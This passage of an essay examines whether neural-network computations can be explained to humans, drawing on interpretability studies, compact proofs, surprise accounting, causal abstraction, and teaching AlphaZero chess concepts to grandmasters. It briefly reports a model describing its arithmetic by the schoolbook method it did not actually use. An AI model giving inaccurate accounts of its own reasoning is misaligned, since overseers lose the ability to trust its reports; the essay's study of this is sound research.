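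The example works because of how the physicists' knowledge fits together. Those who analyse collisions need to know how much the magnets bend the particles' paths, but not how to build a magnet. One physicist can explain the whole discovery in half an hour by leaving out nearly all the details, and a colleague can supply any detail a listener asks about. The group can also handle new cases. If the magnets ran at half strength, their builders could say how the paths would change, and the analysts could say how that would affect the result. It seems reasonable to say that the group understands something that no member fully understands.

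Now suppose that everyone alive shares the arithmetic for GPT-3's one token. With eight billion people, each would have to work for about 22 minutes, plus the time it took to pass the results around. Together they would get the right token, and they could get the next one the same way. But they would understand no more about the network than the woman with her pencil did. Nobody could give the half-hour talk, and if someone asked what would happen with a different prompt, the group could only do all the sums again.

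A group can understand more than any of its members when the explanation divides into parts that people can summarise for one another. Most of modern science and engineering divides this way, so working in groups greatly widens what humans can grasp, but it doesn't help with an explanation that has no such divisions. There seems little reason for "some human" to exclude people working together, though on a strict reading, an explanation only a group can grasp is still one that no human can grasp.

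### Explanatory Optimism

Nobody knows yet whether the computations inside neural networks divide into parts that people can summarise. Researchers who try to interpret networks have to hope that they do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state this hope as a conjecture with two versions. According to the Strong Principle of Explanatory Optimism, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of certain intelligences. The weak version limits the claim to most of their important behaviour.

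The intelligences in question are those that contain "implicit explanatory knowledge" within some "explanatory complexity class". Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the first phrase to mean that a network which has learned to deal with new cases has the reasons for its answers in its internal workings, even if nobody has extracted them. The second phrase extends Deutsch's comparison with computers. Some intelligences might be universal, meaning that they can understand any other intelligence in the same class. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave to future work what the classes are, how to tell which one a mind belongs to, and any argument that the principle is true.

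The scope of the strong version is hard to judge until someone defines the classes. The principle is true by definition if a class contains only intelligences whose workings humans can understand, but very bold if it contains every network that performs well. It also makes generous allowances for human weakness, since people may have sufficient time, memory devices, cognitive tools and good, concise explanations. Including concise explanations assumes a good deal, because the doubt was whether they exist.

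Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the weak version "load-bearing" for interpretability. They think that if it is false, the field will meet obstacles it can't overcome, and that a convincing case against it should make researchers consider working on something else. This seems right if the aim is to understand networks as a whole. Someone looking for one particular mechanism might still find it even if most of the network stayed obscure, as long as the mechanism wasn't in the obscure part. Others don't need the principle at all. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, for example, is betting that every computational phenomenon has an explanation, whether or not people can follow it.

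In their account, the principle matters for more than interpretability. As machines do more of the world's intellectual work, they may be the first to reach new scientific knowledge, and people could live in a world built on knowledge that no human understands. If the principle is true, people could in time learn whatever the machines had learned.

### How much of a network can people put into words?

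Some evidence comes from tracing how networks do particular tasks. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another calculated its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it incorrectly described the school method of carrying the one. The method it had actually used was unfamiliar but understandable. The researchers said their technique gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

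In a larger study from Anthropic, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) examined what a network is ready to put into words, working mainly with the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in its vocabulary, they looked for a pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later. They averaged the effect over a thousand prompts to separate a general readiness to use a word from its use in one context. They call this tool the Jacobian lens, and they use the term J-space for the part of the activity that can be built from a small number of these patterns.

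In the network's middle layers, about 25 of the patterns were typically active at once. The J-space never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the network's activity, a measure of how much that activity varies from case to case.

In one experiment, the researchers told the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's internal pattern for each of two items into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, then swapped one part at a time. The part inside typically carried only 6 or 7 per cent of the pattern's variance, but swapping it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the part outside.

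The researchers also suppressed the most active J-space patterns while the model worked. It could still classify a text's sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find an answer in a passage almost as well as before. But when they suppressed the patterns across the widest range of layers, its accuracy on questions that need two steps of silent reasoning fell to nearly zero. It also became worse at translating, summarising and writing sonnets than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model they had left intact.

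Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that "most" of a network's behaviour, in Weak Explanatory Optimism, might mean most of the variance. These results point to a problem with that measure. Someone could explain nine-tenths of the variance in Claude's activity and still miss nearly everything that its silent reasoning depended on. A person who understood only the J-space would understand the reasoning well but have little idea how the model writes grammatical sentences.

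The other nine-tenths is not necessarily beyond human understanding. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied one, but "adjective" didn't appear in the lens as it read the passage. When they asked which part of speech came next, "adjective" did appear. The model respected the grammar in both cases, so in the first it was using a property that any grammar book explains, without being ready to name it. Much of what the researchers found outside the J-space was similar low-level grammar and bookkeeping. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the rest of the network's activity to the circuits that adjust your posture while you read. You can't report what those circuits are doing, but a physiologist may be able to explain it.

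Finding a word with the lens also doesn't prove that anyone has grasped what the network is doing. Gurnee and colleagues mostly looked for concepts that match a single token, and they say that the lens captures the underlying structure only approximately and incompletely. In roughly the first third of the layers, its output was mostly noise, and they can't rule out that the lens is missing something there. If no human word comes close to describing a pattern, a method that starts from the vocabulary will either miss it or mislabel it. A network full of alien concepts could therefore look much the same through the lens as one full of routine bookkeeping.

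## Whether validity can be defined without a human judge

Suppose an interpretability tool prints a million-line description of one part of a network, and no person can follow it. The tool's developers claim that the description explains what that part does and doesn't just restate the network's arithmetic. They can't support this claim by pointing to readers who understand the description, and showing that it is correct isn't enough, because the arithmetic is correct too.

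If an explanation differs from a brute-force account only because a reader can understand it, then an explanation no human can understand is just a brute-force account. The idea of such an explanation is useful only if there is some test that a description passes or fails regardless of who reads it. Strevens's method of pruning an explanation down to its difference-makers doesn't quite provide that test, because it can leave an enormous list without showing whether a principle could replace it. Other candidate tests measure how short an account is, how much work it saves, or how closely it matches what happens inside the network.

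### Short descriptions

An explanation is usually shorter than what it explains. Wilkenfeld (2019) argues in *Understanding as Compression* that to understand something is to compress information about it into a mentally useful form. A person who understands has a "representational kernel" from which they can generate whatever information they need. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of an idealised pendulum. Instead of storing ten thousand measurements of its position, one can store the equation of motion and the starting conditions, then calculate those positions and the next ten thousand. Random noise cannot be reproduced from anything much shorter than itself.

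The usual objection is that a zip file would count as an explanation. A zip program replaces each repeated stretch of data with a pointer to an earlier occurrence. It might turn the pendulum's measurements into a much smaller file that reproduces all of them, but nobody would call that file an explanation of how pendulums move. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement that a compression help someone understand rules the file out, and so does Wilkenfeld's phrase "mentally useful". *Compressing Graphs* combines Wilkenfeld's idea with the view that understanding involves seeing how the parts of a subject are connected, and treats what a person understands as a graph that can be compressed. These are reasonable claims about understanding, but they all make the definition depend on a human reader again.

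Perhaps the objection can be answered without appealing to a human reader. The equation compresses the measurements far more than the zip file does, and it also gives positions that nobody has measured. So the zip file shows that not every compression is an explanation, but it doesn't rule out that the shortest one is.

That second claim fails for a different reason. The shortest known description of a chess endgame table is the program that generates it, and any principle a grandmaster might discover would probably be longer or less complete. Yet the program doesn't explain why White wins. Running it takes a huge amount of computation, and a good measure of explanation would have to count that computation.

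### Short proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measured the length of proofs about a network's accuracy. The researchers trained 151 small transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of all possible sequences. The researchers then wrote programs that calculate a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights, and proved that each program's bound always holds. They took the length of the whole proof to be roughly the number of arithmetical operations the program performs, so a short program that runs for a very long time makes a long proof.

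The simplest program finds the exact accuracy by trying all 16.8 million sequences, which requires no understanding of how the network works. To avoid checking every sequence, the researchers had to study how the network works. They found that it gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, so 41 gets about 3.4 times the weight of 40, and then copies the numbers with the most weight to its output. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

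This allows shortcuts. The researchers showed that if a network is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers in them, it must also be right on the more varied sequences that they resemble. The proof that uses this fact is called the cubic proof, because its length grows with the cube of the number of values an input can take. Still shorter proofs, the sub-cubic ones, replace parts of the network with simple approximations and assume the worst about whatever the approximations leave out. The results, averaged over the 151 networks, include these:

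| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The last column gives the number of free parameters someone would still need to describe the network's behaviour fully, if the proof is right about its structure. For the brute-force proof, that is one number for each of the 64 possible outputs on every sequence.

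The refinement in the last row reduces the pessimism that comes from adding up worst cases. A proof that uses only the lowest possible value of each of two quantities has to assume that both can be that low at once, even if they can't. The researchers avoided much of this needless pessimism by using the fact that some parts of the network hardly vary in certain respects. This doubled the guarantee and kept the proof about the same length. They also compared networks using proofs of the same type. One of their approximations treats the weight a number gets as depending only on its size, and the guarantee tended to be better for networks where this was closer to true.

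A computer can measure a proof's length and the accuracy it guarantees without anyone having to understand the proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, recommends this method for judging mechanistic explanations from any source. The same method could be used to test the million-line description. If someone could turn the description into a proof that is far shorter than checking every input and still guarantees something close to the network's real accuracy, the description would contain more than the arithmetic does.

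The method doesn't determine which proof to prefer, though. The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than the brute-force one, but the accuracy it guarantees is 4.6 percentage points lower. Whether that makes it the better explanation depends on how much accuracy you are willing to give up for brevity.

The evidence that short proofs are associated with understanding also comes from networks that people already understood. Gross and colleagues worked out the mechanism before writing the proofs, and they say the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. The evidence would be stronger if someone found a short proof for a network that nobody understood, and people then learned something from it.

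A good explanation might also fail to yield a good proof. When the researchers approximated several parts of a network separately, each approximation had a small error. They had no account of how the errors combined, so the proof had to assume the worst combination, which made the guarantee useless. The actual combined error was orders of magnitude smaller than the proof assumed. They suspect there is often no short reason, or none a human could follow, why such errors don't build up.

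### Counting surprises

For that reason, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded this work, thinks proof is too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes heuristic explanations instead. A heuristic explanation gives a best guess, on the assumption that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of pi are zeros, but nobody has found a pattern in the digits either, so it is reasonable to treat them as random and guess that a tenth of them are zeros. The guess can change if someone finds a pattern.

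To measure how much a heuristic explanation explains, ARC adds up two kinds of surprise:

Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Both are measured in bits. Correctly calling one toss of a fair coin carries one bit of surprise, and calling ten in a row carries ten. An explanation's surprise is the number of things in it that just happened to work out, and the lower the total, the better the explanation.

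ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each true or false. An AND gate outputs true if both of its inputs are true, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The inputs feed into a tree of seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates scattered along the wires. They also feed into a second tree of the same shape, and a final OR gate combines the outputs of the two trees. The circuit looks random, but it always outputs true.

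Eight inputs have 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations, and the output could have been true or false for each. With no explanation, the outputs are as surprising as someone correctly calling 256 coin tosses in a row. The total is 0 bits for the explanation plus 256 bits for the surprise, or 256 bits.

Noticing that the final gate is an OR gate lowers the total. An OR gate outputs true for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so a random circuit that ends in one would output true about three-quarters of the time. Specifying that the gate is OR rather than AND takes one bit, so the new total is 1 + 256 log₂(1/0.75), or about 107.25 bits.

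The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each wire in one tree has a matching wire in the other. In each of the eight pairs that carry the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In each of the seven pairs further along, either both wires have one or neither does. These 15 coincidences count for 15 bits.

Because of the NOT gates, the matching wires at the start carry opposite values, so their correlation is −1. If two matching gates receive opposite inputs, and one is an AND gate and the other an OR gate, their outputs are also opposite. If both gates are the same kind, the correlation disappears on average. We have not yet noted which gates are which, so we have to treat them as random, and the correlation halves at each layer, to −0.5, then −0.25, then −0.125 at the final gate. This makes it slightly less likely that both inputs to the final gate are false, and raises the chance of a true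 output from 0.75 to 0.78125. The total is now 16 + 256 log₂(1/0.78125), or about 107.17 bits. That is less than a tenth of a bit below the previous total, although we have accounted for 15 bits' worth of real pattern.

The last pattern is that wherever one tree has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. There are seven such pairs, so this takes seven bits. The correlation now stays at −1 all the way through, which means the second tree always outputs the opposite of the first. One of the two must be true, so the final OR gate always outputs true. No surprise remains, and the total is 23 + 0 = 23 bits.

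The circuit in the example was built by choosing one tree at random and making the other its negation, so there was no reason to expect a better explanation.

Surprise accounting measures an explanation's brevity and accuracy in the same unit, bits, so nobody has to decide how much accuracy a given amount of brevity is worth, as they would when comparing proofs. It can also be used to judge brute-force explanations. ARC asks whether a lookup table is a valid explanation of a network that has memorised a list of facts. An explanation based on how the network generalises is better than the table if its total surprise is lower. If no explanation has a lower total, the table is good enough.

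The endgame table can be judged in the same way. If some principle accounts for the results of a great many positions, the table is a poor explanation by comparison. If there is no such principle, the table is the explanation of why White wins, and a grandmaster looking for a further idea behind the 549 moves would find none. So an account is brute force rather than an explanation if a better account exists. This seems right, but it means that we may not know which we have. Finding a better account would show that the table was brute force, but years of failing to find one would be only weak evidence that none exists.

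For small circuits, ARC's formula can rank a partial explanation above the full one. Suppose a circuit of the same design has four inputs. With no explanation, the total is 16 bits. Noticing the final OR gate reduces it to 1 + 16 log₂(1/0.75), or about 7.6 bits. The full explanation also needs seven pairs of wires and three pairs of gates, so its total is 11 bits, with no surprise left. The observation about the OR gate therefore scores better, although only the full explanation shows why the output is always true.

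ARC could reply that the full explanation accounts for a run of 16 trues from an OR gate with something even less likely, ten more coincidences in the wiring. That is a sensible reply if we want to know whether the pattern is a fluke. But the wiring guarantees the result, however unlikely the wiring was, so it still explains why this circuit behaves as it does.

Surprise accounting also assumes an audience. The circuit's wiring determines its output, so someone who saw every consequence of the wiring at once wouldn't be surprised by the output at all. The 256 bits measure the surprise of someone who can see the gates but hasn't worked out what they do together. Heather Douglas's point that explanations are for finite minds therefore applies to surprise accounting as well, but the finite mind doesn't have to be human and could be a computer with limited processing power.

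### The right answer by the wrong route

A short and accurate account of a network's outputs can still be wrong about how the network produces them. For example, Claude claimed to have done a sum by carrying the one. That method gives the right result for any sum, but Claude had computed the answer differently.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness to deal with this. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful, over some range of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer match the network's. The schoolbook method of addition is behaviourally faithful to a network that adds correctly, but may not be explanatorily faithful.

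This definition doesn't mention a reader, but it allows brute force. The network's own arithmetic counts as a perfectly faithful explanation because it matches the network's intermediate values exactly. To rule that out, the definition has to combine faithfulness with some measure of length or work.

It also requires someone to decide how close a match has to be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that people can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision. At the highest precision, an explanation would have to reproduce a lot of noise. They add that someone must also choose how to measure precision. This choice matters because an explanation could match nine-tenths of the variance in Claude's activity and still leave out its silent reasoning.

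Most explanations also don't predict a network's internal values. "The network checks whether the first two shapes match" predicts a yes or a no, while the layer in question contains hundreds of numbers. To compare the two, a researcher needs a map that translates the numbers into a yes or a no, but a complex enough map can make almost any explanation appear to fit.

### When the map does the work

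A task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees illustrates the problem. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a version with two pairs of objects. The answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no if only one does. An obvious algorithm is to check the first pair, then the second, and compare the results.

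Researchers test whether a network uses this algorithm by transplanting activity from one run to another. Suppose the network is given two circles, then a square and a star. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so it answers no. The researchers then run it on an input whose first pair doesn't match, record the activity that their map assigns to the first check, and put that activity into the original run. According to the algorithm, neither pair now matches, so the answer should change to yes. If the network's answers follow the algorithm in nearly all such tests, researchers call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network.

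In one trained network, no group of neurons corresponded to the two checks, but researchers found patterns of activity that did when they allowed maps that rotate the space of possible activity. Rotation is a linear map, and much of mechanistic interpretability assumes that linear maps are enough.

Geiger and colleagues describe a system that checks the first pair and works out the final answer directly from all four objects, without separately checking the second pair. Under a more generous map, this system counts as following the obvious algorithm, because the map can calculate the missing check from the two results the system does produce. If the first pair matches and the final answer is yes, for example, the second pair must match too. Researchers could also intervene on the missing check, but they would have to replace whole functions in the system instead of changing a value.

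Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this problem is general. They allowed any reversible map from each layer's activity to a new set of variables. They assumed that the possible inputs can be listed, that every layer preserves enough information to tell them apart, that each possible output can be produced by some setting of each layer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps. Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, at least for the kind of transplant researchers normally use.

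Roughly, this is possible because each layer still contains the whole input in some form. A complicated enough map can recover the input, compute what the algorithm would do with it and, after a transplant, put the layer into a state that leads to the required answer. The network then appears to implement the algorithm, even though the map is doing the computation.

The experiments went further than the theorem, since they included networks that couldn't do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm picks a name based on the order in which the names appear. The researchers tested Pythia language models of four sizes, and of the fully trained models, only the two largest could do this task. But with a flexible map, the algorithm perfectly matched models of every size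 even before training, when their weights were random.

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but finding one wasn't always easy in practice. In the matching task, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that copies the first object and then works out the answer in one step. Even their flexible maps matched it only about half the time, probably because they weren't flexible enough.

Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to older arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who showed that on a loose enough definition of running a program, almost any physical object runs almost any program. They are inclined to accept the conclusion for networks. With a map of this kind, you can, at least in principle, control the network in terms of the algorithm, so in a minimal sense the network does implement it. But they think that few such claims explain much. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve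 Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that a network and an algorithm can agree exactly under matching interventions without this showing where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is.

Geiger and colleagues hold that the bad maps fail to generalize to new cases. If a child solves the matching task with shapes and faces by the obvious algorithm, we expect her to solve it with shapes and arrows too, as long as she can tell up from down. A map that matches the algorithm only on the inputs used to construct it gives us no reason to expect success on new ones. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, the match was poor, although their maps had done well on new sentences with familiar names. Nobody has to understand the map to run this test.

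### What people still have to choose

A simpler remedy is to allow only linear maps, a restriction that fits how networks operate. A layer typically starts by taking weighted sums of the activity it receives, so it can easily use any information a linear map can extract. In Sutter and colleagues' language experiments, the success of linear maps also tracked the model's improvement during training more closely than the success of flexible maps did.

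The restriction to linear maps can still be too strict or too loose. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that remember sequences of symbols non-linearly, where the direction of a pattern gives the symbol and its size gives the position. A researcher who allowed only linear maps could miss this. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps link causally unrelated features so that together they behave like the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a tighter rule, which allows linear maps only if they don't enlarge what they map. No proof shows which of these rules is correct, so someone has to choose.

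Geiger and colleagues conclude that claims about what a network implements are tied to our explanatory aims. Claims can depend on these aims without depending on what humans are able to understand. Someone who wants to know how a network will handle unfamiliar names needs a map that works for such names, and whether a given map does is a matter of fact. A machine with the same aim would have the same reason to reject maps that don't work for them, even if it could follow explanations that no human could. The choice of precision also depends on the aim. These choices make explanation relative to interests, which Hempel could accept, but not to human ability.

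The choice of language is a harder problem. ARC counted 22 bits for the patterns that make one tree the negation of the other, because it counted the bits for every pair of wires and gates separately. In a language with a single symbol for "negated copy", the same fact might take only a bit or two. If we chose a language because its symbols stand for ideas that come easily to people, human abilities would affect the score after all.

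The choice of general-purpose programming language can change an explanation's length by only a limited amount. You can always translate a description from one such language into another by adding a translator program, whose length doesn't depend on what you are describing. The translator would be far longer than a 23-bit explanation of a small circuit, but it might add little to an explanation that runs to millions of lines. So the choice of language may matter least for the long explanations that people are least likely to grasp. This limit applies only to length, however, and a description that is easy to unpack in one language may take more work in another.

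It also seems natural to count the map's complexity as part of the explanation's. Sutter and colleagues say that once they give up linear maps, they have no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. Researchers had the same trouble with probes, which are small programs trained to read a particular piece of information from a network's activity. One suggestion was to count the bits needed to describe what the probe does. If we did the same for the map and added those bits to the explanation's length, a map that itself carried out the whole algorithm would make the explanation much longer, and the explanation would lose most of its advantage over a lookup table. We would still need to choose a language for the description.

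Human preferences affect the search for explanations more than their scoring. Sutter and colleagues tested algorithms that people had thought of, such as checking whether two objects are the same. A scoring method could accept an algorithm built on a concept unfamiliar to humans, but someone or something would have to propose it first.

The builders of the tool could therefore defend their million-line description without finding a reader for it. They would have to show that it predicts what happens inside the network on inputs they hadn't used to produce it, with much less computation than the network uses and without relying on a map that does the predicting for it. That would be good evidence that they had an explanation rather than just a brute-force account, but not that the explanation was beyond human understanding, because there might be a shorter one that people could learn.

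## What teaching a concept to people proves about it

The builders of that tool could also skip the scoring, give people a lesson based on part of the million-line description, and test whether they then predict the network better than before. This is the teachability criterion, which accepts a concept or an explanation only if a learner does better after a lesson in it. Unlike measures of length, work and faithfulness, it requires a learner.

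### Michie's three grades

In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie sorted learning programs into three grades, which Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) describe in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. A weak learner predicts better as it gets more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols, for instance as rules. An ultra-strong learner teaches those rules to a person, who then does better than someone who has only studied the same data. People usually improve with practice, so only the extra improvement should count as the machine's contribution.

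The gap between the second grade and the third was already known from chess. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) recall in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* that early programs learned decision trees, branching series of questions about a position, to predict how many moves away a win was in certain endgames. Anyone could read the trees, but they were so complicated that chess experts struggled to understand them.

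Michie was grading machines, and one can judge whether a machine teaches well without holding a particular view of explanation. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) goes further, holding that in practical settings something is an explanation only if it fulfils an explanatory function. It treats Michie's top grade, ultra-strong learning, as the closest match to that requirement. This turns a test of how well machines teach into something like an ability-relative account of explanation. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes making ultra-strong learning a central objective for AI systems that do research, but adds that a mathematician and an experimental biologist may need different explanations. If so, the same discovery could pass the test with one and fail it with the other.

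### Examples and rules

According to Muggleton and colleagues, nobody had documented an attempt to meet Michie's highest standard in the thirty years after he proposed it, mainly because researchers had no agreed way to measure whether a person had understood a rule. Muggleton's team adapted a measure from school reading tests, in which a child reads a short passage and answers questions about it. Their participants read a short logic program and answered questions about what followed from it. The team defined the program's comprehensibility as the participants' average accuracy.

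In one example, X is *p* to Y if X is *p1* to somebody who is *p1* to Y, where *p1* means being someone's father or mother. If John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother, then John is *p* to Harry, which is easy to see once you notice that *p* means "grandparent". In their first experiment, Muggleton and colleagues found that comprehension depended on the program's complexity and on whether it contained symbols without meaningful names.

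The second experiment tested Michie's standard. The participants couldn't learn a certain relation from examples alone, but they could apply it correctly when given a definition produced by a program called Metagol. Muggleton and colleagues conclude that some concepts are hard for people to discover but easy to understand once stated.

If the researchers had taught the relation only by example, they would have failed. Someone might have concluded that it was too hard for people, even though a short definition was enough to teach it.

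### A lesson that made people worse

Ai and colleagues wanted to know whether a machine's explanation could do harm. They measured its effect by subtracting the average score of people who learned by themselves from the average score of people who also got the explanation:

Effect of explanation = score with explanation − score without it

They needed a simple game that adults wouldn't already play perfectly, so they disguised noughts and crosses. In their Island Game, two players take turns to occupy nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding all three territories on an island or three that produce the same resource. Each winning set corresponds to a line in noughts and crosses, but the territories aren't laid out in a grid, so people are less likely to recognise the game.

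A program learned rules for winning a game. Its rule for winning in two moves uses pairs, where a pair is two of your marks in a line whose third place is empty. The rule calls for a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none, because your opponent can block only one of yours. The rule for winning in three moves contains this rule. It calls for a first move that gives you exactly one pair, which your opponent has to block, and results in a position from which you can win in two.

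The main comparison included 58 of 90 online workers, selected because their first scores were middling. Everyone answered 15 questions, five each about positions they could win in one, two and three moves. They then practised on nine more and saw the right answers. Half also saw explanations, in words and pictures, based on the program's rules. Finally, everyone answered rotated and flipped versions of the first 15 questions.

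The explanations made no clear difference to wins in one move. For wins in two moves, the 29 people who had seen them did better than the 29 who hadn't (p = 0.028). For wins in three moves, the group with explanations started level with the other group and then got worse (p = 0.005). Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect, perhaps because the adults already knew the game and the schoolchildren had too much to take in.

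Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with what they call a cognitive window, which has two limits. An explanation does harm if learning it means searching through more possible rules than the learner can manage, and it doesn't help if applying it takes at least as much mental work as solving the problem directly. The rule for winning in one move saves no work, since you can just look for the winning move. The next rule may have helped because it lets you count pairs instead of looking ahead. The rule for three moves has seven parts, and people's written answers suggested that they could manage between two and four. The theory is plausible, but those numbers come from the same experiment it is meant to explain, so it still needs a test on new people.

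Learning only part of a rule can be worse than learning none of it. One player stopped the opponent from taking an island when an immediate win was available. People can obviously understand a three-move win in noughts and crosses, so this experiment clearly shows a group failing to learn a real, understandable strategy from an explanation of it. Ai and colleagues leave open how anyone could examine "non-explainability", and say that the question bears on the limits of scientific explanation.

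A better score is direct evidence that people can use an explanation on new cases, but not that they understand it as a whole. The researchers asked a separate group of participants to explain their moves in writing. Among people who had seen the explanations, only two of 37 answers about two-move wins were of high quality. The real proportion may be higher, because the researchers mostly asked about moves that were wrong or slow.

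People also helped write the machine's explanations. Ai and colleagues adjusted the translation of the rules into English by hand, and *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) reports that all earlier work of this kind relied on templates written by experts. It tried explanations written by large language models instead, and concluded that they were not yet good enough to teach people its chosen strategy.

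### The machine as teacher

In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), Mario Krenn and colleagues use teaching to test whether a machine understands a scientific theory. A human or machine teacher explains the theory to a human student, and a referee then questions the two separately. If the referee can't distinguish the quality of their explanations, Krenn and colleagues say the teacher has scientific understanding. They build on de Regt's idea that understanding a theory means seeing its consequences without calculating. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) notes that Michie's three grades also influenced their classification of the ways AI can contribute to science.

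The test seems much better at showing that a machine understands than that it doesn't. The teachers on the planet where everyone can keep track of fifty kinds of molecule would fail to teach a human student about cells, but it would be odd to conclude from our limits that they didn't understand cells.

### Looking for concepts in AlphaZero

In these experiments, people knew or could easily read what the machine had learned. It is harder to teach something that nobody has a name for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, using the chess program AlphaZero, which had learned by playing itself without studying human games. They released an earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, in October 2023.

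"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful and contains nothing irrelevant. In practice, it represents a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. When AlphaZero examines a position, one late layer of its network produces a list of 16,384 numbers. A concept vector is another list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the position's score for that concept.

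Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's search to find such a vector without knowing what it stood for. Before each move, the program compares many possible lines of play and chooses one. If the chosen line works by increasing something, such as the activity of the program's pieces, it should score higher on the concept at each step than a line the program rated worse. If it works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, it should score lower. The researchers looked for the vector that met all these conditions with the smallest total size, which tends to make most of its entries zero. They also used worse lines that branched off at different moves, so that fewer vectors would fit by accident.

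This method produces many vectors. Some correspond to ideas every chess player knows, and some apply to only one position. The researchers focused on positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move, because such positions should involve something the program learned late. They then applied two filters.

The researchers first taught each concept to another machine. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program on fewer than a fifth of the relevant positions, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained the same version on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Training on a concept's positions produced faster improvement. In 50 passes through a small set, the earlier versions reached a level that would have taken between 10,000 and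 250,000 rounds of ordinary training.

Lessons on a concept's positions also helped more with random positions than lessons on random positions did. So the concept positions may have been better training material in general, besides anything they taught about the concept.

This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that the student not know the concept at the start. Many candidates may therefore have been removed without a failed attempt to teach them, so the figure doesn't measure the share of concepts that couldn't be taught.

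The second filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each vector from the network's activity patterns on positions from AlphaZero's own games, and then from its patterns on positions from grandmasters' games. They kept the vector only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining vectors. Of a thousand candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

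This measures what appears in games, which isn't quite the same as what people know. Schut and colleagues point out that human players try to exploit an opponent's limited strength, time or energy, while AlphaZero aims for the best move. A grandmaster might therefore know an idea well but seldom play it.

### Four grandmasters

The human students were four of the world's strongest grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but without a name or description of the concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

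| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, and together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51.

In one puzzle, White can put a bishop on e3, the natural move and the one the grandmaster chose. AlphaZero instead moves the bishop to g5, where a black pawn can attack it by advancing to h6, and only then retreats to e3. This looks like a wasted move, but the pawn's advance weakens the defence around Black's king. A few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and end up better off. If the pawn were still on h7, White would be lost. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

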